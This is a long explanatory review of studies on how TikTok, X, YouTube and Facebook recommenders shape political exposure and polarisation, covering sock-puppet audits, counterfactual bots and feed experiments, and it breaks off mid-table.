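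A TikTok feed can favour one party without being personalised. Suppose 60% of the political videos in everyone's feed are Republican. A Democrat and a Republican then see the same mix, so the recommender hasn't responded to their politics, and the feed suits the Republican slightly better only by coincidence. In a pure filter bubble, 70% of the political videos each user sees might come from their own party, with no overall advantage for either party.

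The audit found a mixture of these patterns. Personalisation gave both parties' accounts more congenial videos than the untrained accounts received. The skew made Republican feeds more one-sided and Democratic feeds less so. It also exposed Democratic accounts to the other side mostly through attacks on their own party, which is not the kind of exposure people hope for when they recommend a more varied news diet.

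Ibrahim and colleagues also report that feeds became more partisan as the election approached. Each account lasted only a week, and later weeks used new accounts, so this trend doesn't show that the slant grows with use. Within a single week, the amount of political content jumped after training and then declined, but it stayed well above the level for untrained accounts.

The cause of the skew is uncertain. The researchers built 48 models of what TikTok would recommend if it relied only on public metrics such as likes, comments, views and followers, and the actual skew was larger than the models predicted. In the 2025 version of the study, they estimated that a hidden measure of engagement would have to differ between the parties' videos 98 times as much as likes did to explain the gap. But outsiders can't see how long people watch each video, and likes may be a poor guide to watch time.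 Also, eight of the twelve Democratic sources of training videos were officeholders, whereas the Republican sources were more often independent creators, so TikTok may have treated the accounts as belonging to different kinds of audience.

The Republican skew of 2024 and the left-wing lean that Pecher and colleagues found in January 2026 may have a common cause. In both cases, TikTok recommended more content hostile to the president's party, which was Democratic in 2024 and Republican in 2026. This may be because attacks on whoever is in power are plentiful or engaging. Neither team tested this explanation, and their methods differed considerably.

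### TikTok's change of owner

In January 2026, TikTok's Chinese parent company, ByteDance, finished transferring TikTok's US business to a group of American firms led by Oracle and Silver Lake. The US Justice Department says TikTok now operates independently of ByteDance and has updated its algorithms, according to The Straits Times' *TikTok ban lifted from US government devices* (2026). Techdirt's *bytedance* page reports that ByteDance kept a 19.9% stake and that users stayed on the same app.

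Most of the TikTok results therefore come from the app under its old owner. The election audit ended in November 2024, the comment audit took place in April 2025, and Pecher and colleagues ran 64 of their 68 accounts in September 2025 and the other four in the month of the transfer. Such results may not last even without a change of owner. Pecher and colleagues cite Mosnar, Skurla and colleagues (2025), who re-examined earlier TikTok audits and found that they reproduced poorly and stayed valid only briefly.

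### Whom Twitter suggested following

Sock-puppet audits of X have also found both personalisation and a political skew. Ye, Luceri and Ferrara ran 120 sock-puppet accounts during the 2024 election. According to Yan and Wu's description of the results, left-leaning and right-leaning accounts both saw mostly content from their own side. In *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025) report that right-leaning authors gained most from X's practice of showing users posts by people they don't follow.

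A platform can also shape a feed earlier, by suggesting whom to follow, which the studies of Facebook's logs didn't measure. *Echo Chambers in the Age of Algorithms* (Duskin, Schafer and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of these suggestions on Twitter from September to December 2022. The researchers created 20 accounts that each began by following one candidate in a close US Senate race. Half of the accounts then followed everyone Twitter suggested in its "Who to follow" box. The other half ignored the box and followed people whom their existing contacts had retweeted. The researchers also examined 928 real followers of the same candidates.

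The table gives the average share of followed accounts that leaned towards the candidate's side. The remaining accounts were neutral or leaned the other way.

| First account followed | Twitter's suggestions | Retweeted accounts | Real followers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic candidate | 41% | 51% | 47% |
| Republican candidate | 20% | 79% | 43% |

Networks grown without Twitter's recommender were more homogeneous than those grown with it, especially on the right. Two accounts that started with a Republican ended up following more left-leaning than right-leaning accounts after taking Twitter's suggestions. For accounts that started with a Republican, tweets about false or misleading election claims made up 0.21% of what they could see if they followed the suggestions, and 0.74% if they followed retweets.

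The suggested accounts were also more likely to follow one another, so the networks were structured like echo chambers even though they were politically mixed. Researchers who looked only at who followed whom would have wrongly concluded that the networks were politically uniform.

The comparison depends on Duskin and colleagues' choice of alternative. Partisans tend to retweet their own side, so following retweets easily builds a partisan network. Twitter also suggested much more popular accounts than the retweet method did, typically with hundreds of thousands of followers rather than tens of thousands, and many popular accounts probably have little to do with politics. Real followers fell between the two methods, which would make sense if people combine a platform's suggestions with their own choices.

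Each group had only five accounts, and one had four after a suspension, so a few early suggestions could have changed the averages. The accounts also never liked or posted anything, so Twitter had little evidence of their politics beyond whom they followed. Elon Musk bought the company during the experiment, and Twitter has since restricted researchers' access to its data, so Duskin and colleagues could not repeat the audit on the changed platform.

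## Studies that separate the recommender's effect from the user's preference

Neither browsing panels nor sock puppets can show on their own how partisan a person's viewing would have been without the recommender's choices. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024) combined the two methods in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*. They had bots imitate real people for a while and then follow only recommendations, and compared what the bots watched with what the same people went on to watch.

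### Four bots with the same history

The histories came from a panel of 87,988 Americans whose desktop browsing Nielsen recorded between October 2021 and December 2022. The researchers took runs of 120 consecutive YouTube videos from people who had watched at least 140, and sorted these histories by the politics of the news in them. About two thirds were centrist and about 1% were mostly far-right. The main experiment used 32 centrist and 93 far-right histories, deliberately over-representing heavy viewers of far-right videos. Hosseinmardi and colleagues call these 125 histories "focal users", though the far-right ones came from at most 90 people.

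In early 2023, they took each history through three steps:

1. Four bots, each logged in to its own Google account, watched the first 60 videos in the same order. YouTube therefore had the same viewing history for all four.
2. One bot, the control, went on to watch the person's next 60 videos.
3. The other three watched 60 videos that YouTube recommended. One always took the "up next" video at the top of the sidebar, one picked at random from the first 30 videos in the sidebar, and one picked at random from the first 15 on the homepage.

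YouTube's recommendations vary by chance even between identical accounts, so the team planned three repetitions for each history. This produced 1,304 trajectories, each one bot's sequence of 120 videos. The bots watched each video for half as long as the person had, up to ten minutes, which compressed months of viewing into two or three days.

Each video got the partisan score of its channel, which earlier work had estimated partly from Reddit data. The scores averaged 0, with a standard deviation (a measure of their spread) of 0.08. A score within 0.08 of zero counts as centrist, a score from 0.08 to 0.16 as right, and anything higher as far right. Left-wing channels have negative scores. The researchers then calculated

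preference = partisanship of the user's path − partisanship of the recommended path

For example, if a man's own next videos average 0.18 and the up-next bot's videos average 0.10, his preference is the difference, 0.08. He watched videos further to the right than he would have by following only YouTube's top recommendations.

### How far the paths diverged

On average, all three kinds of recommendation led to less partisan viewing than the control bot's, and the difference was larger for more partisan viewing histories.

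| Rule the bot followed | Estimated preference | In standard deviations | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up next | 0.029 | 0.36 | 5.5% |
| Random sidebar video | 0.016 | 0.20 | 3.4% |
| Random homepage video | 0.047 | 0.59 | 6.6% |

These differences are modest. A drop of 0.029 would move someone's average from 0.17, just inside the far-right range, to 0.14, which counts as right. The estimates are baseline values from a regression that also includes how long ago the paths split and how many centrist, right-wing and far-right videos the history contained, so they may differ from the gap for an average viewer. Each extra far-right video among the first 60 added about 0.003 to the up-next gap, so ten of them added about as much as the baseline. For centrist viewers, who make up most of the population, a 2023 preprint by Hosseinmardi and colleagues reported an effect size below 0.2,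 which is small by the usual convention.

The last column of the table shows the share of the variation in the gap that the regression explains. The low figures mean that the gap differed greatly between people and between videos, for reasons the regression doesn't capture. They don't measure how much of people's viewing comes from preference, so this experiment doesn't show that preferences explain most of what people watch.

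A lower score also doesn't have to mean more balanced politics. If a bot moved from far-right commentary to cookery, its average would probably fall towards zero even though it hadn't seen any left-wing arguments.

The gap stayed about the same over the 60 steps. Hosseinmardi and colleagues take this as a sign that viewing doesn't become more extreme, which would count against the claim that the slant grows with use. But the gap would also stay constant if the user's path and the recommended path both drifted right at the same speed.

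The experiment also helps to explain why, in the team's earlier browsing study, people who watched a burst of far-right videos watched more of them afterwards. After bursts of two to four far-right videos, people generally watched more partisan videos than the bots that followed recommendations did, and the gap grew with the length of the burst. This suggests that people watched more because their interest was growing, not because YouTube responded to the burst by recommending too many such videos.

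The main experiment had no far-left viewers, but a smaller one with far-left histories gave similar results. Results were also similar when the bots for the 17 heaviest far-right histories subscribed to their three most-visited channels.

### How quickly the recommendations changed

In a second experiment, the bots simulated people who lose interest in far-right videos. Each bot watched either 30 or 120 videos from one of 44 far-right histories, then switched to the history of a randomly chosen centrist viewer. The "forgetting time" is the number of videos a bot watches after the switch before YouTube's recommendations look like those for a centrist with no far-right history.

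The average scores of both the sidebar and the homepage became roughly neutral after about 30 videos. The length of the far-right history made no difference in the sidebar, but a longer history slowed the change on the homepage, where a few far-right videos still appeared after 90 videos. In the Annenberg School for Communication's account of the study, Hosseinmardi explains that the homepage depends more on a person's preferences and the sidebar more on the current video.

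These bots watched centrist videos regardless of what YouTube recommended. A person trying to give up far-right videos may still click on one that appears on the homepage, and the recommendations would then take longer to change. Other platforms may also respond more slowly. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026) found that TikTok users may struggle to remove content they no longer want, partly because the most effective control, a "Not Interested" button, is hard to find.

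### Did YouTube help to form the preferences?

The control bot's path doesn't show what a person would have watched without a recommender. The people in the panel were using ordinary YouTube, so some of the 60 videos counted as their own choices were probably recommendations they had accepted. The formula therefore measures what a person's selection adds by comparing someone who chooses among recommendations, searches and subscriptions with a bot that accepts recommendations blindly.

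The bots also gave YouTube less information than a real person does. They had a history of 60 videos rather than years of viewing, and no record of activity on a phone or other websites. Chouaki, Nazir and Siby (2026), in *Auditing the Impact of Cross-Site Web Tracking on YouTube*, had sock puppets read news articles on other websites and then open YouTube. In preliminary results from 100 sock puppets, the recommendations became slightly more similar to known false claims in a browser that allowed tracking, but not in one that blocked it. If partisan reading has a similar effect, the bots' recommendations may have been more moderate than those the real people received.

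A more fundamental objection is that earlier recommendations may have shaped the user's preferences. Suppose a man watched weightlifting videos in 2017, and YouTube recommended a far-right commentator who also talked about fitness. He liked the commentator, subscribed, and by 2022 was watching every episode. A bot trained on his 2022 history would get recommendations more moderate than what he watched. The formula would attribute the whole gap to his preference, even though he might never have found the commentator without the recommender.

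Hosseinmardi and colleagues describe these preferences as "exogenous", meaning that they come from outside the system, but their experiment doesn't test this assumption. Chaney and colleagues call the underlying problem "algorithmic confounding", which arises when researchers study a recommender with data from people who have already been using one. The problem is harder to resolve here because the histories begin in October 2021, and some viewers may have formed their habits before YouTube changed its recommender in 2019. Hosseinmardi and colleagues restrict their conclusions to the period after that change, but viewers kept their earlier tastes and subscriptions.

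Some evidence suggests that small changes in recommendations can have lasting effects. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a campaign that altered at most one recommendation in 400 on a video platform where the average user receives about 400 videos a day. Total use rose by about 2% during the campaign week, and engagement stayed higher for several weeks, apparently because the recommender adapted to the change. An experiment on X also found that people kept following accounts they had discovered through its algorithmic feed. Both results make it risky to treat present behaviour as independent of past recommendations, though neither shows that YouTube created far-right viewers.

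### A feed of random posts

For *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, Kalra (2025) ran an experiment in India with a platform similar to TikTok. The platform replaced the personalised feed with random posts for 2 million users and left it unchanged for 6 million. Kalra measured exposure to "toxic" posts, meaning political posts that a Google tool rated as abusive, and focused on attacks on India's Muslim minority.

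Over a month, people with random feeds saw 27% fewer toxic posts on average than people with ranked feeds. Among people who had previously seen the most toxic posts, those with ranked feeds saw 38 and those with random feeds saw 49% fewer. Among people who had previously seen the fewest, those with ranked feeds saw 10 and those with random feeds saw 13. So the algorithm had been showing more toxic posts to people who engaged with them and fewer to people who didn't, which fits the claim that recommenders favour congenial content.

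Users' preferences persisted when the ranking was removed. Users with random feeds were 18% more likely to share a toxic post when they saw one. They also spent 35% less time on the app. In *Algorithmic Drivers of Online Behaviour* (2026), a later account of the experiment, Kalra attributes the fall in views of toxic posts mainly to lower use of the platform by people with a strong interest in them. A survey precise enough to detect a change of five percentage points found no difference in political attitudes.

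Kalra concludes that behaviour depends mostly on existing tastes, and assumes in a model of the platform that these tastes are fixed. The experiment shows that these tastes can outlast a month of random posts, but they could still have developed over years of personalised ones.

### Adding news to viewing histories

Yu, Haroon and colleagues (2024) changed YouTube's recommendations without the company's cooperation by adding videos to people's viewing histories (*Nudging recommendation algorithms increases news consumption and diversity on YouTube*). They first tested the method on 8,600 sock puppets, which replayed the histories of 215 American adults. Adding news videos equal to 10% of a history raised news recommendations to 1.86 times their earlier level, and adding 50% raised them to 3.64 times.

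They then recruited 2,142 frequent YouTube users for an experiment between November 2022 and January 2023, and analysed the 1,188 who took part for long enough and watched enough videos. A browser extension recorded each participant's recommendations and viewing for four weeks. In the second and third weeks, it played a news video in a hidden tab every ten minutes for one group. Of every four such videos, one came from a left-leaning channel, two from centrist channels and one from a right-leaning channel. A second group saw a banner about the benefits of news, and a control group saw ordinary YouTube.

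The table shows the share of news among the videos that YouTube recommended to the group with hidden videos, and among those they watched.

| News videos | Week 1 | Weeks 2 and 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended | 7.9% | 16.4% | 19.0% |
| Watched | 4.5% | 18.7% | 8.7% |

In the control group, news stayed at about 8% of recommendations and 4% of viewing during the first three weeks. Changing the recommendations changed what people watched, but the banner telling them that news was good for them had no measurable effect on viewing. Li and colleagues calculate from the same experiment that each extra percentage point of news in the recommendations was associated with 1.36 extra percentage points of news in viewing.

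Viewing fell by more than half in the fourth week, after the hidden videos had stopped, even though YouTube was still recommending plenty of news. This may be because people returned to their usual interests, or because the week fell at Christmas or New Year for most participants.

Yu and colleagues also compared the two directions of the feedback loop from one day to the next. A 1% increase in the news share of recommendations led to a 0.16% increase in the news share of viewing, while a 1% increase in viewing led to a 0.02% increase in recommendations. They conclude that recommendations influence viewing more than the reverse.

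This conclusion may hold for a single day but not for longer periods. One day's viewing adds little to a long history, so it would barely change the next day's recommendations even if they depended entirely on that history. The same experiment shows how much history matters, since hidden videos doubled the share of news that YouTube recommended.

The extra news had no measurable effect on affective polarisation, political participation or the accuracy of people's beliefs. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that two weeks may have been too short for such an effect.

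### How both results can hold

Hosseinmardi and colleagues found that partisans watch more partisan videos than YouTube recommends. Yu and colleagues found that people's viewing changes when their recommendations change. These findings are compatible because a viewer who always picks the most partisan recommendation will watch more partisan videos than the average recommendation, but will still watch different videos if the recommendations change.

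Yu and colleagues found both effects in their own data. They scored the slant of news and political videos by who shared them on Twitter, so these scores aren't comparable with the bots' scores. Positive scores are right-leaning.

| Participants | Recommended, week 1 | Watched, week 1 | Recommended, week 4 | Watched, week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Very conservative | 0.35 | 0.59 | 0.24 | 0.46 |

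In both weeks, conservatives watched videos further to the right than their recommendations. This supports Hosseinmardi and colleagues' main finding. It also answers part of the objection that their bots lacked information, because these recommendations were made to real people. But when the recommendations moved towards the centre, so did the viewing. The size of the shift is uncertain because only a quarter of the participants were Republicans, and fewer people were active in week 4.

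The experiments also measured different choices. Yu and colleagues mainly changed how much news people saw, and many people may watch whatever is on the homepage without caring much whether it is news. People who already follow politics may care far more about which side a video takes. A recommender could then have a large effect on how much news someone watches and a smaller effect on the slant of that news. A change in YouTube's algorithm is unlikely to explain the different conclusions, since the experiments took place within a few months of each other.

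In *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems*, Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West (2023) examined why sock puppets found partisan recommendations while browsing records suggested that recommendations weren't the main route to extreme videos. They simulated 600 users and 600 items in five political categories, with a recommender that suggested what similar users had chosen. When a new user started with a far-right item and then picked recommendations at random, the far-right share of recommendations rose from about 13% to 17% in 20 steps. When users chose according to their tastes, they never picked extreme items more often than they would have from the whole catalogue without a recommender.

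This happens because extreme items appeal strongly to a few people and hardly at all to everyone else, so most users pass over them and the recommender suggests them less often. The simulation used a single set of numbers, and Horta Ribeiro and colleagues present it as a possible explanation rather than a realistic model of YouTube. It also kept every user's tastes fixed, which leaves out the possibility that the man who came for weightlifting videos acquired a new interest from a recommendation.

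## What X's ranked feed shows real users

A browser extension can save a real user's ranked feed at the moment researchers collect the chronological feed she would otherwise have seen. The user, the accounts she follows and the day's news are the same in both, so any systematic difference must come from the ranking, including its choice of posts from accounts she doesn't follow. Unlike a bot, she can say what she thinks of each post. The chronological feed is an imperfect benchmark, though, because people find some of the accounts they follow through ranked feeds.

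Researchers often describe the difference as amplification. Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi (2023), in *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter’s recommender systems*, calculate it for any group of accounts that a user follows:

amplification = (share of the group's posts that the user saw) / (share of all followed accounts' posts that the user saw) − 1

Suppose the accounts Maria follows publish 200 posts in a day and she sees 40 of them, or 20%. If 50 of the 200 come from angry accounts and she sees 15 of those, or 30%, the amplification of angry accounts is 0.3/0.2 − 1, or 50%.

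### Angrier political posts

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) collected tweets from the ranked and chronological feeds of 806 American Twitter users between 11 and 27 February 2023, after Elon Musk bought the company and before he renamed it X. Participants used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. For each participant, a browser extension saved the first ten tweets in the ranked feed, and the researchers collected the ten newest tweets from the accounts that person followed.

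Participants then rated the tweets in random order. For every tweet, they described the author's emotions and their own, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. For political tweets, they also judged the slant and whether the author was hostile to political opponents, and said whether the tweet made them feel better or worse about each side.

Milli and colleagues' earlier version of the article, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published, gives the main results for political tweets as percentages:

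| Political tweets | Chronological feed | Ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| Expressed anger | 52% | 62% |
| Expressed hostility to the author's opponents | 38% | 46% |
| Came from the reader's own side | 48% | 50% |
| Came from the other side | 11% | 16% |

The ranked feed had fewer moderate tweets than the chronological feed and more from both the reader's political side and the opposing side, but the increase was larger for the opposing side. Among tweets that took a side, the reader's own side accounted for 81% in the chronological feed and 76% in the ranked one. Milli and colleagues therefore found no evidence that Twitter's ranking contributed to a filter bubble.

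These figures depend on readers' judgements, and partisans may see hostility where others don't. The researchers therefore had a language model, GPT-4, answer the same questions about the tweets, and the results were in the same direction. The sample is a bigger problem, because the participants came from an online panel of paid workers and were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general.

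### What people react to and what they say they want

If Maria writes a furious reply to a post that mocks nurses, a recommender records the reply as engagement and may look for similar posts. If asked, she would say she didn't want more of them. Economists would call her reply a revealed preference and her answer a stated preference.

Participants rated tweets from the ranked feed slightly higher overall than those from the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated the ranked feed's political tweets lower, by 0.18. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed, so the ranking seems to have held their attention even though they liked its political tweets less.

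It is unclear whether platforms should trust what people say over what they do. Someone may tell a researcher that she wants serious journalism because it sounds better than celebrity gossip, but people can also regret what they choose. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* compared recommendations based on what people actually wanted with ones based on what they ideally wanted. People were more likely to choose the recommendations based on their actual preferences and enjoyed them more, but felt less well off afterwards and were less willing to use the service again.

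Milli and colleagues also tested a feed based on stated preference, made up of the ten tweets each participant most wanted to see out of the roughly 20 they had rated. This feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's ranked feed, but almost all of the reduction in partisan tweets came from removing tweets by the other side. Hostility towards the participant's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same.

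A feed that gave people what they said they wanted would therefore have been closer to a filter bubble than Twitter's own. This may be partly because the pool of tweets was small and Twitter had selected about half of it for engagement. Participants might have welcomed polite tweets from the other side if there had been more of them. When the researchers broke ties between equally wanted tweets by choosing the less hostile ones, the feed became much less hostile without showing people more of their own side.

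### Values and angry replies

In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (2026), Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues compared people's feeds with their values rather than their party. They recruited 715 American X users in September and October 2024, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. Participants answered a survey about 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition and personal security, and installed an extension that saved their "For You" and "Following" feeds. A language model trained on human ratings scored each post for the values it expressed.

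The analysis covered only posts from accounts that users had chosen to follow, and examined which of those posts X promoted to the "For You" feed. This restriction isolates the effect of ranking better than Milli and colleagues' comparison, where only one of the feeds included posts from unfollowed accounts.

The researchers compared the order in which each person ranked the 19 values with the order of those values in the posts. A correlation of 1 means the same order and −1 means the reverse. The posts of followed accounts matched people's values moderately well, at 0.30, with no difference between Democrats and Republicans. The values that X amplified had a correlation of −0.15 with people's own, with −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans. A repeat of the study found −0.20 for Democrats and 0.04 for Republicans, so the mismatch appeared again only for Democrats.

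X tended to promote posts that expressed values such as tradition, security and respect for rules, and to demote posts about caring for others. For example, if a user cared most about helping others and least about tradition, X would leave out many of the posts she followed people to see.

Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are responsible. They recorded what participants did in the 24 hours after installing the extension, and compared participants' values with those of the posts they reacted to:

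| Reaction | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Replied | −0.07 | 0.06 |

People liked and reposted what matched their values, but what they replied to had almost no relation to their values. Replies made up only 6.8% of reactions, but they may have had a large influence on the ranking. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) reports that a document Twitter released with its code in 2023 gave a reply 27 times the weight of a like, or 150 times if the post's author engaged with the reply.

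In an invented example, Maria has a 10% chance of liking a post that thanks nurses and a 0.1% chance of replying to it. She has a 0.1% chance of liking a post that mocks nurses and a 1% chance of replying. With a weight of 1 for likes and 27 for replies, the scores are

thanks nurses: 0.10 + 27 × 0.001 = 0.127

mocks nurses: 0.001 + 27 × 0.01 = 0.271

The insulting post scores more than twice as high, although she is about nine times as likely to react to the kind one. If she replies to the insulting post, the recommender may predict that she is more likely to reply to similar posts, and show her more of them.

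The evidence for this loop is thin. The team had 961 reactions from 149 people to posts with value scores, and only about 65 of these (6.8%) were replies. The team didn't test whether replying changed anyone's later feed. The weight of 27 is from 2023, and nobody outside X knows what the weight was in autumn 2024. Bekavac and Mayer examined the code that X released in 2025, in which all 30 ranking weights are set to zero because X keeps the real values elsewhere.

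A simpler explanation is that X promoted the same kinds of post to everyone. The study seems to have estimated one set of amplified values for all participants and then compared each person's values with it. If so, it can't show that X learned what provoked each Democrat. The posts that got the most reactions across the platform also expressed values closer to those of Republicans. A ranking that favoured those posts would therefore match Democrats' values less closely, even if no Democrats had written angry replies.

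News coverage claimed more than the study found. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), published by the university institute that helped fund the research, reported that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. The study found the opposite for likes and reposts, which were much more common than replies. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) described the promoted posts as "ragebait", or posts designed to make people angry. But the researchers scored values, and a post praising tradition can conflict with a reader's values without being designed to anger them.

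### What X says it changed

Moon (2026) reported in *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow* that in July 2026 X began to favour posts and replies between people who follow each other. According to the trade news site Social Media Today, Nikita Bier, then X's head of product, told users that the ranking had lacked information about these mutual follows, and that this made replies feel like a battleground full of strangers.

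Bier had left that job by 18 August, the day after Epstein and colleagues' study appeared. He confirmed that angry replies had been causing people to see more ragebait, but wrote that this was no longer true. X had multiplied the weight of predicted replies by 15 for friends' posts, and he said this had cut ragebait about tenfold, but he gave no data. Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* disagreed based on its reporter's own feed, which is also weak evidence.

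If the change works, it may make feeds more congenial, because Epstein and colleagues found that the accounts people follow tend to share their values. Researchers would have to capture feeds again to find out.

In October 2026, Musk announced that X's ranking would rely less on likes, reposts and replies, according to Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm*. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread about the published code, a user named Mick reports that a predicted reply between people who follow each other earns 20 points, while a predicted like earns 0.708. X also seems to be preparing to ignore predicted replies to posts designed to attract them, though Mick couldn't confirm that this change was active.

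Repeating the studies has also become harder because researchers can no longer assume that the "Following" feed is chronological. Social Media Today reported that X now uses its language model, Grok, to sort that feed by default.

### Which accounts gained

Musk's account gained the most from Twitter's ranking in February 2023. Efstratiou and colleagues reanalysed the feeds that Milli and colleagues had collected, using 188 left-leaning participants and 188 right-leaning ones with similar backgrounds. Musk appeared in the chronological feeds of 94 of these 376 people and the ranked feeds of 179. Right-wing commentators such as Jack Posobiec also gained. News organisations lost reach, with the Associated Press appearing in 40 fewer people's ranked feeds than chronological feeds, and the *New York Times* in 33 fewer.

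Right-leaning accounts as a group gained visibility, and left-leaning accounts lost it. A similar pattern existed before Musk bought Twitter. In *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, Huszár, Belli and colleagues (2021) compared ranked feeds with the feeds of nearly two million accounts that Twitter had kept in chronological order. They found that in 2020, ranking amplified the main right-wing party more than the main left-wing party in six of seven countries.

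Efstratiou and colleagues argue that right-leaning accounts gained because of their behavior rather than their politics. Accounts did better if they posted more tweets that stirred up conflict, or if Musk had recently replied to or retweeted them. Once the researchers adjusted for these and other differences, right-leaning accounts had no advantage over neutral ones.

This explanation is incomplete, because left-leaning accounts remained at a disadvantage after the same adjustments. Musk's attention also favored the right. He had interacted with 99 of the right-leaning accounts, about twice as many as chance would predict, and with 28 of the left-leaning ones, about half as many as chance would predict. Adjusting for his attention could therefore hide a political advantage that came from his own preferences. He may also have replied mostly to accounts that the ranking had already made prominent.

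### Opposing posts and the filter bubble

In the captured Twitter feeds, the share of congenial content was on average lower with ranking than without, which counts against the claim that the algorithm favours such content. The feeds would seem to support the claim if the benchmark were an even mix of left and right, since people saw about three times as many political tweets from their own side as from the other. But the chronological feed was even more one-sided, so most of this imbalance came from who people followed.

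The average also combines different results for Democrats and Republicans. Efstratiou and colleagues compared the accounts in people's ranked feeds with a baseline in which each political group appeared in proportion to the accounts people followed. Their counts imply that, excluding neutral accounts, the congenial share fell from 87% in the baseline to 73% in the ranked feed for Democrats, and rose from 89% to 92% for Republicans. More than three quarters of Milli and colleagues' participants leaned left, so their average mostly describes left-leaning people.

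Personalisation may have had little to do with the Republican figures, even though they look like a small filter bubble. Right-leaning accounts became more prominent in the feeds of Democrats, Republicans and independents alike, a pattern similar to TikTok's Republican skew before the 2024 election.

A feed can worsen political division even when it shows people views they oppose. Participants in Milli and colleagues' study felt worse about the other side, by 0.17 standard deviations, and slightly better about their own, by 0.08, after reading political tweets from the ranked feed than after reading tweets from the chronological feed. These were immediate reactions to single tweets and may have faded within minutes, but Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) found political effects in a seven-week experiment, reported in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*.

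Showing people fewer tweets from the other political side might not improve how they feel about it. Milli and colleagues built a feed from users' stated preferences that contained fewer of these tweets than Twitter's ranked feed, but the two feeds did not differ significantly in their effect on how people felt about either side. The stated-preference feed still contained about as many attacks on the other side as the ranked feed.

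## Experiments on Facebook, Instagram and a copy of YouTube

People whose feeds match their politics may have become partisan because of those feeds, or they may have such feeds because they were already partisan. Researchers can separate these explanations by randomly assigning people to different feeds. The groups start with similar politics on average, so if their opinions later differ by more than chance would produce, the feed is responsible. Random assignment is therefore the most direct test of the fourth component claim, that exposure changes opinions.

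An experiment that finds no difference tells us little unless it was large enough to find one. The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true effect that an experiment has a good chance, usually 80%, of detecting. For two equal groups with n people in total, it is roughly

minimum detectable effect = 5.6 / √n

in standard deviations. An experiment with 400 people would often miss an effect smaller than 0.28, while one with 23,000 could detect an effect of 0.037. Researchers can do better still if they also survey people beforehand, because people's earlier answers predict much of the variation in their later ones.

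Cunningham, an economist who used to work at Facebook and Twitter, wrote *How Much Has Social Media Affected Polarization?* about the experiments that Meta and outside academics ran in 2020. The essay puts the growth of affective polarisation in the United States at 1.1 standard deviations over 40 years, so an effect of 0.03 is about one average year's growth.

### A chronological feed during the 2020 election

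*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior?* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) describes one of these experiments. About 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users took part (Princeton SPIA, *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election*, 2023). From 24 September to 23 December 2020, some of them had a chronological feed and the others kept the platform's usual ranking. The researchers expected the chronological feed to make people less polarised, but also less well informed about the campaign and less active in politics (Iyer, *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, 2023).

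People used the platforms less when their feeds were chronological. The University of Texas at Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms* reports that participants with ranked feeds spent 73% more time per day than the average monthly user, and those with chronological feeds 37% more. So the volunteers were heavy users, and the chronological feed cut their time by about a fifth. According to Iyer, some of them spent more time instead on TikTok and YouTube, which also rank their feeds.

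On Facebook, the chronological feed contained 15% more political content and 69% more content from untrustworthy sources, but 43% less uncivil content. On Instagram, political content rose by only 5% and content from untrustworthy sources by 22%, and uncivil content didn't fall.

The chronological feed also reduced the share of Facebook content from like-minded sources, from 53.7% to 48.1%, and the share from cross-cutting sources, from 20.7% to 18.7%. Excluding sources with no clear leaning, like-minded sources supplied 72% of the content in both feeds. Facebook's ranking had increased partisan content from both sides by about the same proportion, at the expense of sources in the middle, so these figures don't show that the algorithm favours congenial content over opposing content.

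After three months, the two groups didn't differ significantly in affective polarisation, issue polarisation, political knowledge or turnout. By the formula above, a simple comparison of two equal groups of this size could detect an effect of about 0.04 on either platform. Adjusting for earlier answers would lower that figure, and weighting the sample to resemble all users would raise it. Cunningham puts the effect on affective polarisation at less than 0.03 in each of the three experiments that changed Facebook's feed.

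This is good evidence that switching to a chronological feed for a few months doesn't calm partisans. It is weaker evidence about filter bubbles, because the switch hardly changed the balance between the two sides. Frances Haugen, the former Facebook product manager who disclosed thousands of the company's internal documents, also objected to the timing. She argued that by autumn 2020 thousands of users had already joined huge groups, whose posts would have flooded a chronological feed (Stars and Stripes, 2023).

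### A third less content from like-minded sources

In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) directly changed the political balance of the feed. Their experiment ran on the same dates and covered 23,377 American adults on Facebook. Half kept their usual feed. For the other half, Facebook demoted everything posted by friends, pages and groups that shared the participant's politics.

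An internal Facebook program estimated each user's politics on a scale from 0 (left) to 1 (right), and the researchers scored pages and groups by their audiences. They classified sources scoring 0.4 or below as liberal and those scoring 0.6 or above as conservative. Because they scored sources rather than individual posts, a conservative cousin's baby photo counted as conservative content. The researchers demoted such posts deliberately, arguing that nonpolitical posts can also hint at political identity. They used the strongest demotion that wouldn't leave some people's feeds nearly empty.

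The table compares the two experiments. The last row leaves out sources with no clear leaning.

| Source of content on Facebook | Usual feed | Chronological feed | Like-minded sources demoted |
|---|---|---|---|
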